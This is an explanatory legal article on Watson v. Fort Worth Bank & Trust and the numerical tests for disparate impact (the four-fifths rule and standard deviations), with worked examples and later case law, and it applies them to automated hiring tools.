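# Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988) and numerical thresholds for discrimination in automated hiring

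## How US law tests hiring practices for unequal effects

Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank with about 80 staff, applied for four promotions from February 1980 onwards. The bank had no formal criteria for these jobs and left the choice to supervisors, all of them white, who chose a white candidate each time. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee could challenge such a system for its unequal effects, under the doctrine of disparate impact, without proving that any supervisor meant to discriminate. Four of the eight justices who took part added that no fixed mathematical formula determines how unequal the effects must be.

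Employers now score résumés and rank applicants with software that can also calculate each group's success rate to several decimal places. People who build or regulate these systems want to know which figures are acceptable. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the old test of whether a selection tool measures what the job requires still applies to a résumé-scoring program. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the main employment discrimination statute. The EEOC's technical assistance document *Title VII and AI* (2023) likewise discussed how existing law may apply to selection tools that use AI. That law is decades old, and most of it developed around paper tests and diploma requirements.

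### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Its central provision, section 703(a), has two parts. The first makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person, or to treat that person worse, because of one of these traits. The second makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in a way that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" because of such a trait.

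Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected trait, for example by throwing away applications from Black candidates. The plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory intent or motive, usually from circumstantial evidence, because few managers write their motives down.

In a disparate impact case, the employer applies a neutral rule to everybody, but the rule shuts out one group far more than another. If the employer cannot justify the rule, the rule is unlawful even if nobody intended that result. The phrase "disparate impact" does not appear in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*.

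Duke Power ran a steam station in North Carolina where, in the 1950s, it confined Black employees to the Labor department. The best-paid Labor job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the other four departments. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for work outside Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two tests, the Wonderlic test of cognitive ability and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 18% of Black men. The racial gap was wider on the tests. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a battery that included both tests, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

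The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. Duke Power had even offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of schooling for employees without diplomas. But Chief Justice Burger wrote for a unanimous Court that good intent does not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and have nothing to do with measuring job capability. The company had never studied whether its requirements predicted good work, and employees hired before the requirements existed were performing satisfactorily without meeting them.

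Burger also limited the doctrine, writing that Congress had not guaranteed a job to every person regardless of qualifications and had outlawed preference for any group, minority or majority. Title VII itself sets similar limits. Section 703(h) permits professionally developed ability tests, as long as the employer does not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Under section 703(j), no employer has to give a group preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance in its workforce. An unequal result can therefore start a case, but the employer may still have a complete defense.

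### The three steps of a case

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the usual order of proof and reports on a Justice Department opinion that would make every step harder for plaintiffs. The plaintiff must first show a significant statistical disparity and tie it to a particular practice, such as a written test, a degree requirement or a scoring program. An unbalanced workforce alone is not enough, because the imbalance might come from who applied or from another stage of hiring. A plaintiff who shows both the disparity and its link to the practice has made a prima facie case, and the employer must then respond.

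The employer's answer is business necessity: the practice is related to the job and the business needs it. In *Griggs* the Court spoke of a "manifest relationship to the employment in question", and since 1991 the statute itself has put the burden of proving the defense on the employer. A common way to carry it is a validity study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, recognize three sorts, and the EEOC (2024) text still describes them:

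- A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores on the procedure predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance.
- A content study shows that the procedure is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the procedure measures some characteristic, and that this characteristic matters for success in the job.

Validity depends partly on how the employer uses the scores. Under the Guidelines, evidence that supports using a pass mark may not be enough to support ranking candidates if ranking has a greater adverse impact. This distinction was written for paper tests, but it is also relevant to hiring software, much of which ranks candidates.

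Even a valid practice can fail at the last step if the plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. Suppose a warehouse uses a general reasoning test that does predict performance, and the plaintiff shows that a short work trial predicts it equally well and rejects fewer Black applicants. The warehouse would then have trouble justifying the test. The EEOC expects employers to search for suitable alternatives as part of a validity study and, where two procedures are "substantially equally valid" for the purpose, to use the one with the lesser adverse impact.

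Only the opening step asks how big a disparity is, and two yardsticks dominate the answer.

### The four-fifths rule

The older yardstick began in California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals to advise it on employment testing, and the guidelines it published in October 1972 contained an 80 percent test. The federal agencies took the test over in the Uniform Guidelines six years later. It needs one division:

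impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Under the federal rule in 29 CFR 1607.4(D), if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A rate above four-fifths of the highest generally will not count as such evidence.

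The word "generally" in that sentence allows for exceptions, and the EEOC text lists them in both directions. A smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

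The exception for small numbers makes sense because a single hire can change the result substantially. If an employer hires five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.60, and one more Black hire raises it to 0.80. When the numbers suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records and employs fewer members of a group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

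The agencies first measure adverse impact across the whole selection process for a job, which the Guidelines call the "bottom line". If the process as a whole shows no adverse impact, they will not usually take action over a single component, such as a test. This policy describes how the agencies use their own discretion and does not bind private plaintiffs. The Guidelines may not last. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

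### The standard-deviation test

The other measure came from a criminal case. A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida in 1972 for burglary with intent to rape. After his conviction, he argued that the county kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the county's population but 39% of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years (339 of 870).

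In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he had made a prima facie case, and in footnote 17 Justice Blackmun worked through the statistics. If the county had drawn names at random, about 688 of the 870 would have been Mexican-American. Any random draw misses its expected value by a little, and the standard deviation measures how large a miss to expect:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

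Here *n* is the number of people drawn and *p* is the group's share of the population. With *n* = 870 and *p* = 0.791, the standard deviation is about 12. The county's total was 349 people below the expected number, or about 29 standard deviations, and Blackmun put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. He added that, as a general rule for large samples, a social scientist would doubt that the draw was random if the gap was more than "two or three standard deviations".

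Three months later, the Court applied this method to Title VII in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two school years the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. Whether that was suspiciously few depended on which labor market was used for comparison. If the market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of its teachers were Black, the expected number of Black hires was 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the share fell to 5.7%, the expected number fell to 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which market was right.

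Both cases concerned deliberate discrimination, not disparate impact. Partida had to show purposeful exclusion under the Constitution, and the government argued in *Hazelwood* that the district discriminated deliberately. The reasoning suits those claims because ruling out chance is a step towards inferring a motive. It is less clear why the same calculation should determine whether the effect of a neutral rule is big enough to matter. The Court also disclaimed, in a closing line of the *Hazelwood* footnote, any suggestion that "precise calculations of statistical significance are necessary", and the *Watson* plurality was similarly cautious about both yardsticks.

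### One set of applicants, measured both ways

Suppose an employer hires 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact.

For the standard-deviation test, the usual formula with two groups of applicants is:

gap = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

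The two selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the numbers of applicants in the two groups are n₁ and n₂, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants, which is 135 of 300, or 0.45. The difference between the rates is 0.15, and the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/100) is about 0.061. Dividing 0.15 by 0.061 gives a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations. If race made no difference to selection, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about once in 70 times.

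The formula from *Castaneda* gives a different answer on the same facts. A third of the applicants are Black, so one would expect 45 Black people among the 135 hires. The standard deviation is √(135 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 5.5, so the shortfall of ten hires is only 1.8 standard deviations. Blackmun's formula treats each selection as a draw from a population so large that removing one person leaves the proportions unchanged. That was reasonable for 870 jurors from a county of 181,535 people, but it is wrong for an employer that hires nearly half of its applicants, because the result then varies less by chance. An analyst who used the footnote's formula here would report a gap below two standard deviations, when the better figure is 2.5.

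A disparity of 2.5 standard deviations exceeds the lower figure in the Court's phrase "two or three standard deviations" but not the higher one. Analysts often use a threshold of about two, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time.

The two measures agree in this example, but the impact ratio describes how large the disparity is, while the standard-deviation test describes how hard it would be to explain by chance. For the same pair of selection rates, the standard-deviation result grows with the number of applicants, so the two measures can disagree in very small or very large pools. Neither result makes the employer liable. A ratio of 0.70 and a gap of 2.5 standard deviations give the plaintiff a good start on a prima facie case, but the employer can still prove business necessity.

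### Four jobs for a threshold

A threshold is a number that a measured disparity must reach before some consequence follows. People who argue about whether the law should have one often have different consequences in mind, and using a threshold of 0.80 can be sensible for one purpose but reckless for another.

A court could treat a numerical threshold as settling whether the plaintiff has shown a disparity at all, or even whether the employer has broken the law. A mistake could lead to a judgment against an innocent employer or leave a rejected applicant with no remedy.

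Triggering an investigation is the use closest to the four-fifths rule's original purpose, since its text describes what the "Federal enforcement agencies" will generally regard as evidence. An agency can't investigate every employer, and a crude number may be good enough for choosing among them. If the agency picks an employer that has a good explanation, the employer can give it and the agency closes the file.

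A legislature could make employers publish or hand over their figures once a disparity reaches a certain size. Federal record-keeping already works a little like this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer generally need not keep information on each component of its selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. The employer may use a method other than the four-fifths rule to determine adverse impact, but must have a justification for that method available.

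A software developer could use a numerical threshold to constrain a hiring model's design, either by refusing to release any model whose impact ratio on test data falls below 0.80 or by adjusting the model until it passes. The developer would be using the threshold before anyone has applied for a job and before anyone has asked whether the disparity is justified. This also changes who gets selected. If the developer meets the threshold by treating applicants differently according to race, a measure meant to prevent disparate impact may itself be disparate treatment.

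## What the justices said in Watson and why they fixed no number

Clara Watson had nine years' experience as a cashier at a Montgomery Ward store when Fort Worth Bank & Trust hired her as a proof operator in August 1973. She became a teller at the drive-in facility in January 1976 and moved up to commercial teller in the main lobby in February 1980. Her lawyer, Art Brender, told the justices that the bank had four Black employees when she arrived, none in a job that customers could see (U.S. Supreme Court, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 1988).

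Over the next year she applied for four supervisory jobs. Judge Johnson (1986) described who got them in *Clara Watson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust, Defendant-appellee*. In February 1980 the bank chose Richard Burt, a white man who ran the bookkeeping department, to supervise the lobby tellers, and Pat Cullar, a white woman who was a commercial teller, to supervise the drive-in tellers. A year later both jobs opened again, and Burt gave the lobby job to Cullar and the drive-in job to Kevin Brown, a white teller. Johnson, writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, accepted that Burt and Cullar had more relevant experience than Watson. He was "more troubled" by Brown, who clearly had less. The bank had pointed to Brown's time supervising temporary staff at Six Flags Over Texas, an amusement park.

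The bank posted its vacancies and had bought a written evaluation form, but it had no formal criteria, so the supervisor over each vacancy used their own judgment to fill it. One supervisor testified that nobody had ever given her guidelines for hiring or promotion. Another said that "fifty or a hundred things" might enter into a decision. Somebody at the bank had apparently told Watson that tellers handled a lot of cash "for blacks to have to count".

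Watson resigned in August 1981 and sued that October. The trial judge treated her own claim as one of disparate treatment. He found that she had made a prima facie case, that the bank had given legitimate reasons for each promotion decision, and that she had not shown those reasons to be pretexts. The Fifth Circuit affirmed. Under its precedents, an employee could challenge a discretionary promotion system only by proving intent, so the court did not consider whether the system had an unjustified disparate impact.

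Other appeals courts disagreed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1987), filed at the Court's invitation before the justices took the case, counted two circuits that rejected disparate impact claims against subjective decisions and four that allowed them. In four more, including the Fifth, panels had contradicted each other. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the matter.

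### The figures at trial

Watson's statistics looked strong. According to Brender, the bank had hired 3.5% of Black applicants and 14.8% of white applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.24. Black employees rose by 0.18 of a pay grade a year and white employees by 0.53. Brender also described a regression in which, over four years, Black employees were between 1.22 and 1.38 pay grades behind white colleagues with comparable education, experience and time in the job.

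Brender said the bank called no statistical expert of its own. McGee and Spence (1987) argued for the bank in *Brief for Respondent* that Watson's expert had left out at least 28 applicants, had not allowed for differences in qualifications, and had assumed that the bank had a vacancy whenever a Black person applied. The trial judge relied on other figures to reject the hiring claim. Black people made up about 13% of the bank's workforce, compared with 11.8% of the county's population and 10.2% of the metropolitan area's. In the city of Fort Worth, however, they made up 22.8% of the population. Johnson expressed "grave concerns" about using population figures instead of the bank's actual applicants, but his court dismissed the hiring claims without deciding the point.

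Only Watson's promotion claim reached the Supreme Court. Bruce McGee, who argued for the bank, told the justices that just two Black employees had sought promotion. Johnson's list of candidates shows how little such small contests can prove. For the lobby job in 1981 he named two Black candidates and two white ones, so a random draw would have picked a white candidate half the time. For the first job in 1980 he named one Black candidate and three white ones, so a random draw would have picked a white candidate three times in four. Brender replied that his figures covered many more decisions, because they counted every rise in pay grade. Whether Watson had enough data therefore depended partly on whether a rise in pay grade counted as a promotion.

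### What the two sides wanted

The question before the Court was whether the *Griggs* test applied when an employer left decisions to its supervisors' discretion. Neither lawyer asked the justices to set a number, but the two thresholds came up when a justice asked whether plaintiffs had to make a different initial showing for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. Brender thought they did. He said the "two or three standard deviations" of *Castaneda* applied to claims about intent, while a plaintiff under *Griggs* could rely on the 80 percent rule and would not necessarily need statistical significance.

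In a part of the opinion that a majority joined, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that proof of unintentional discrimination should not require "less evidence than is required to prove intentional discrimination". She did not mention the 80 percent rule there, but her statement is hard to reconcile with the lighter test that Brender had in mind.

Brender mainly argued that an employer that had to justify its tests but not its hunches would evade the requirement by relying more on hunches. He also argued that objective and subjective methods could not be cleanly separated, since an essay test counts as objective even though somebody has to judge the essays. Harper, Land and colleagues (1987) supported him in *Brief for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law*, arguing that nothing in Title VII exempted subjective practices and that employers would still have the defense of business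 necessity. Brender also described how a bank might validate what he called a "gut-level system". It could write situations that a supervisor might face, from a missing Social Security credit to an attempted forgery, and compare the answers of employees it had promoted with those of employees it had passed over.

McGee and Spence thought this hopeless. They wrote that nobody could make a subjective judgment objective "by merely ascribing numbers" to it, and that common sense already showed that honesty and reliability mattered in any job. They argued that an employer that could not validate its judgments could either give up interviews and adopt a wholly objective system, or keep its judgments and quietly hire to a quota. They expected most to choose the quota. The U.S. Department of Justice had given the same warning. Williams, McDowell and colleagues (1987), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of the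 Equal Employment Advisory Council*, wrote for an employers' association that any disparity large enough for a prima facie case would "inevitably lead to a finding of discrimination".

At the oral argument, McGee said he would have to recommend a quota to his own client. Justice Antonin Scalia was not persuaded that this set the bank apart from employers that used objective tests. Those employers could validate their tests, he said, but keeping a balanced workforce was usually cheaper, and his impression was that most employers did that instead. If so, *Griggs* already created the pressure McGee feared, and exempting subjective systems would not remove it.

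### Why discretion did not escape *Griggs*

On June 29, 1988, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Watson on the question it had agreed to decide. All eight participating justices accepted that disparate impact analysis can apply to subjective or discretionary decisions. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not take part.

O'Connor's first reason resembled Brender's. Most selection systems mix tests with judgment, and courts would generally have to classify a mixed system as subjective. She imagined the employer in *Griggs* keeping its diploma requirement and aptitude test but adding a brief interview. So long as neither requirement was absolutely decisive, the company could give them "almost as much weight as it chose" without having to justify them. A rule exempting subjective systems, she wrote, might effectively abolish disparate impact analysis. The same reasoning would apply to an employer that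 uses software to rank applicants and then has a recruiter speak to the leading candidates.

O'Connor's other reason was that proof of intent could not deal with "subconscious stereotypes and prejudices". Her example was the remark about Black tellers counting money. If unsupervised discretion has the same effects as deliberate discrimination, she saw no reason for Title VII to cover only the deliberate kind. She also said that leaving promotions to supervisors is not suspect in itself and may be quite reasonable in a small business.

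The majority stopped there. O'Connor went on to describe how courts should handle the evidence in such cases, but only three colleagues joined that part: Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Justice Byron White and Scalia. Their discussion, on pages 991 to 999 of the official report, contains the passage about mathematical formulas.

### Quotas, "innocent causes" and section 703(j)

O'Connor began with the bank's warning about quotas, which she largely accepted. Employers often defend a written test with a validation study, but it is hard to measure qualities such as tact, loyalty and good judgment, or success in jobs that depend on them. If statistics alone were enough to bring a case, and an employer could defeat it only with a validation study, a cautious employer might conclude that its safest course was to have no disparity at all. She predicted that such an employer would make sure it met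 its quotas but would describe them in euphemisms.

She then wrote that it was "completely unrealistic" to suppose that unlawful discrimination alone explains why people do not spread themselves across jobs and employers as the laws of chance would predict. That assumption would make statistics seem more conclusive than they are. She also thought it unrealistic to expect employers to find and explain the "myriad of innocent causes" behind an unbalanced workforce. She did not list these causes, but in Watson's case the candidates' experience and the number of people who chose to apply would be obvious possibilities.

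She cited section 703(j), the provision on preferential treatment and workforce imbalance, and summarized it as meaning that employers need not avoid "disparate impact" as such. That summary goes somewhat further than the text. Section 703(j) compares an employer's workforce with the population of a community or the available labor force. It does not mention the rates at which a test or a supervisor accepts applicants from different groups, which were central to cases like *Griggs*, so an employer could satisfy section 703(j) and still have to defend its test.

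Quotas would not have been a lawful solution either, which is why O'Connor called the employer's position a "Hobson's choice". She noted that a public employer that adopts quotas can violate the Constitution. McGee and Spence argued that a private employer's secret quota would itself break Title VII, because it would lack the safeguards that the Court required of voluntary affirmative action plans. Four justices signed this part of the opinion, but Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote separately in *Watson*, had expressed the same worry in an earlier testing case. O'Connor quoted his statement that a rule leaving employers "little choice" but quotas would be far from what Title VII intended.

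Her remedy was to make the early stages of a case more demanding. Because the Court was extending disparate impact to a new kind of decision, she thought it "imperative" to explain why the standards of evidence would protect employers. The refusal to adopt a formula appears in one part of that explanation.

O'Connor was concerned that plaintiffs might start cases too easily, and a high fixed threshold could have met that concern just as well as having no threshold did. She never argued that a fixed number would cause quotas, and it could have either encouraged or discouraged them. A published threshold would give a nervous employer a hiring target, but it would also let an employer with a small disparity know that it was safe.

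### The passage and its footnote

Under O'Connor's standards, a plaintiff must first identify the particular practice that she blames for the disparity. The plaintiff must then prove causation, with statistics "of a kind and degree sufficient to show" that the practice excluded people because of their membership in a protected group. O'Connor wrote that disparities must be "sufficiently substantial" to raise an inference of causation. The famous words that the Court's formulations "have never been framed in terms of any rigid mathematical formula" are a subordinate clause in the same sentence.

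She supported this with phrases from six earlier decisions. In *Griggs* the requirements had disqualified Black applicants at a "substantially higher rate". In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a 1975 case about aptitude tests, plaintiffs had to show that the tests selected people in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicants. None of the six phrases contains a number, and they blur the distinction between a disparity's size and its statistical significance.

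O'Connor explained in footnote 3 why she went no further. She started with the four-fifths rule, which some lower courts had used when they wanted more specific guidance. Critics had attacked it "on technical grounds", she wrote, citing law review articles from 1978 and 1983. She did not repeat their criticisms, but one obvious weakness is that the rule gives unstable results for small groups.

The agencies had written the rule as an enforcement standard for themselves, and she next noted that in court it had "not provided more than a rule of thumb". A judge could consult it, but a ratio above or below 0.80 did not settle the point for either side.

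O'Connor also declined to set a threshold in standard deviations, a measure courts had borrowed from jury-selection cases such as *Castaneda*. She agreed that statistical methods could be useful under Title VII, but wrote that the Court had "not suggested that any particular number" of standard deviations could settle whether a plaintiff had a prima facie case in what she called the complex area of employment discrimination. She did not explain what made employment more complex than jury service. One plausible reason is that a fair jury list should look roughly like a random draw from the eligible population, while employers do not try to hire at random.

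O'Connor also found no consensus around any other mathematical standard. Judges appeared to have weighed disparities case by case, and she approved, quoting the Court's statement in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that statistics "come in infinite variety" and that their usefulness depends on "all of the surrounding facts and circumstances". In Watson's case, for example, the bank looked fair when the trial judge compared its staff with the county's population, but very unfair when Brender compared how its applicants had fared.

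These reasons differ in strength. The technical criticism and the variety of statistics are objections to a fixed number, although the technical criticism applies to only one number. The other reasons describe the law in 1988: how lower courts treated the four-fifths rule, what the Supreme Court had not said about standard deviations, and what judges had not yet agreed on. A later consensus or a better measure would weaken them. O'Connor seems to have seen this, because she limited her approval of the case-by-case approach with the words "At least at this stage of the law's development". She did not write that a numerical standard would be impossible or unlawful, or that Congress could not enact one.

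### How many justices agreed to what

A plurality opinion has the support of more justices than any other opinion on the winning side, but not a majority of those taking part. O'Connor's standards of evidence had four votes out of eight, so they are not a holding of the Court. The other four justices responded to them in different ways.

| Justices | Does disparate impact cover discretionary decisions? | The passage on how large a disparity must be | Who must prove business necessity? |
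|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, Rehnquist, White, Scalia | Yes | Wrote or joined it | The employer only produces evidence, and the plaintiff keeps the burden of proof |
| Blackmun, Brennan, Marshall | Yes | Did not join it, but had "no quarrel" with its account of the plaintiff's burden | The employer |
| Stevens | Yes | Thought it too early to say | Thought it too early to say |

In a footnote of his own, Blackmun wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the plurality's description of the plaintiff's burden of showing a significant disparity, and he cited pages 994 to 997, which include footnote 3. It is fair to say that seven justices accepted, or at least did not dispute, that no formula governs the size of the disparity, but not that seven joined the passage, because Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion. He also had reservations about the pages he cited. O'Connor had written there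 that the plaintiff must isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity. Blackmun answered that an employer could not use this requirement to avoid liability if its process was so poorly defined that nobody could identify a specific criterion.

He also observed that the plurality did not need to discuss burdens and standards of evidence, since the only question before the Court was whether disparate impact applied. That further reduces the passage's authority. The justices did not use it to judge any statistics, including Watson's.

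Blackmun disagreed with O'Connor mainly about what happens once the plaintiff has shown a significant disparity. O'Connor wrote that the employer then had only to produce evidence of legitimate business reasons, while the burden of proving discrimination stayed with the plaintiff "at all times". Blackmun called this "flatly contradicted" by the Court's own cases. In a disparate treatment case, he reasoned, the plaintiff's first showing only supports a guess about motive, so a plausible answer from the employer should be enough. In a disparate impact case, he argued, the numbers directly establish the harmful effect, so the employer should have to prove that the effect is justified. O'Connor's view on burdens prevailed briefly after *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), until Congress rejected it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

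The dispute also matters for thresholds. If a disparity is mainly evidence of its cause, as O'Connor's talk of inference suggests, the natural question is how well the figures rule out other explanations. Blackmun treated the disparity as the injury itself. On that view, the number of people the practice shut out is also relevant, and a trivial difference would matter little even if it were measured very precisely.

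Blackmun said that business necessity "cannot be reduced, of course, to a scientific formula", because it depends on the business and the job. He was discussing how an employer may justify a disparity, whereas O'Connor's remark about formulas concerned how large a disparity a plaintiff must show. Blackmun wrote that it would not be enough for the bank merely to assert that discretion let it find the best people, and he pointed to evidence that Watson could use against that claim. An evaluation six months after Kevin Brown's promotion had rated him only "close to being 'competent'", and he resigned soon afterwards.

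In a single page, Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that *Griggs* applied but thought it "unwise" to announce a new interpretation of the earlier cases before the trial court had made findings about Watson's statistics and the bank's explanation. He wrote that such cases involve "too many variables" for a general discussion without particular facts. In a sense he took context more seriously than the other justices did, since he would not say even in general terms how courts should use it. O'Connor replied that lower courts needed guidance.

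### Whom the missing formula helped

The four justices plainly preferred judgment to a fixed rule, which can help plaintiffs whose cases a crude cut-off would shut out. A plaintiff whose figures give an impact ratio of 0.85, for example, can still argue that the disparity is substantial. But the lack of a number can also hurt plaintiffs, because one with a ratio of 0.70 has no guarantee that it will be enough. O'Connor presented the whole discussion as a set of "constraints" on disparate impact claims.

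Her next paragraphs were about the employer's freedom to attack the plaintiff's figures. Neither courts nor defendants have to assume that the statistics are reliable, she wrote, and she gave examples of what might be wrong with them:

- The data set may be small or incomplete, or the expert may have used a poor technique.
- The pool of applicants may include people who lack the minimum qualifications for the job.
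- Black applicants may score lower on a test that has no pass mark and is only one of many factors, in which case the lower scores do not automatically keep them out. An appeals court had rejected a claim against Sears, Roebuck & Co. partly on that ground.
- The plaintiffs may have failed an examination at a high rate because they did not study seriously for it, as another court had found in a case from Los Angeles.

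The Sears example could matter a good deal for software that gives recruiters a score without a cut-off. A plaintiff would have to show what the recruiters did with the scores, and a gap between the groups' average scores would not be enough. The first item on the list already gave the bank a defense. Brender had conceded at the argument that impact would be hard to prove against small employers because they make too few decisions.

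O'Connor also made the employer's defense easier. She wrote that employers did not have to produce formal validation studies, even for standardized tests. The Court had previously let New York's transit authority exclude methadone users from all its jobs, whether or not they were safety-related. It had also accepted a police department's written test because the test predicted success at the training academy, regardless of whether it predicted performance in police work. She expected discretionary decisions to be even easier to defend because, in her view, managers obviously need qualities that no test can measure. Blackmun objected that this would reward an employer for abandoning neutral criteria in favor of "vague generalities".

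In the full passage, O'Connor used context mainly in the defendant's favor. She concluded that the "high standards of proof" in disparate impact cases were enough to keep employers from adopting quotas, and a flexible test for the size of a disparity was one of those standards. Her reasoning also allows a judge to use that flexibility to help a plaintiff, but she gave no example of this.

### What happened to Watson's case

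The justices did not decide whether Watson had proved a disparate impact. Neither lower court had examined her statistics under that theory. O'Connor, again writing for the majority, warned that the data might be "too small to permit any meaningful statistical analysis". She left the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the case needed to go back to trial.

After the U.S. Supreme Court returned the case, each side asked the Fifth Circuit for judgment in its favor. On September 15, 1988, Judges Goldberg, King and Johnson denied both motions without giving reasons and sent it back to the District Court. Neither the justices nor the Fifth Circuit judges said whether the gap between 0.18 and 0.53 of a pay grade a year, at a bank with nine or ten Black employees, was "sufficiently substantial" to make a prima facie case.

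## How Congress and the lower courts have handled the missing number

O'Connor's standards of evidence in *Watson* fell one vote short of a majority because Kennedy did not take part. He supplied the missing vote on June 5, 1989, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* by five votes to four. White wrote the opinion, joined by Kennedy and the other three members of the *Watson* plurality.

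The case came from salmon canneries in remote Alaska, which opened only for the summer runs. Filipinos and Alaska Natives did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines. White workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had found a prima facie case by comparing the two workforces. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% of those for office jobs.

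White rejected this comparison because canning-line workers were not a pool of qualified candidates for jobs such as doctor, electrician and boat captain. He wrote that courts should generally compare the people who hold the disputed jobs with qualified people in the labor market, or with qualified applicants if labor market figures are hard to obtain.

White then adopted two of O'Connor's positions. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practices they challenged and show that each had a "significantly disparate impact". White thought this was manageable, since plaintiffs could demand the employer's files in discovery and the Uniform Guidelines required many employers to record the effects of their selection procedures. He also held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, while the plaintiff had to persuade the court that discrimination had occurred.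 The practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, but it did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable". Blackmun, dissenting, accused the majority of going out of its way to make the *Watson* plurality opinion the law. He thought proving each practice's separate effect would be impossible in this case.

White did not repeat O'Connor's words about mathematical formulas, and he set no threshold. He noted that the size of the disparity between the two groups of cannery workers was irrelevant because they were the wrong groups to compare. *Wards Cove* gave O'Connor's view of the burdens a majority but added no authority to her remarks on numbers.

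### What Congress changed in 1991

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress rejected White's rule on the burden of proof and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. Under the new provision, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), the plaintiff must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Producing some evidence is no longer enough, so the law now matches Blackmun's position in *Watson* on this point.

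Congress said it wanted to codify the concepts of job relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. For less discriminatory alternatives, it restored the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Court had decided *Watson* almost a year earlier, so neither provision specifically rejected it.

Congress did not define how large a disparate impact must be. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit considered whether a small but nonrandom difference was enough and found little help in the wording. Its dictionary defined "disparate" as "markedly distinct" but also listed "different" as a synonym. The Supreme Court also gave no figure in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where it described the prima facie case as a showing of "a significant statistical disparity" and nothing more.

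Congress did not change O'Connor's passage on the size of the disparity, and lower courts still quote it. Congress also kept her requirement that the plaintiff identify a particular practice, but added an exception.

### Processes that nobody can take apart

Under the exception in section 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i), a court may analyze an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff demonstrates that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". This addresses much of Blackmun's complaint about impossible proof. It does not change how large the disparity must be, and the employer can still defend the process as a business necessity. Under the next clause, an employer that shows that a specific practice does not cause the disparity need not justify that practice.

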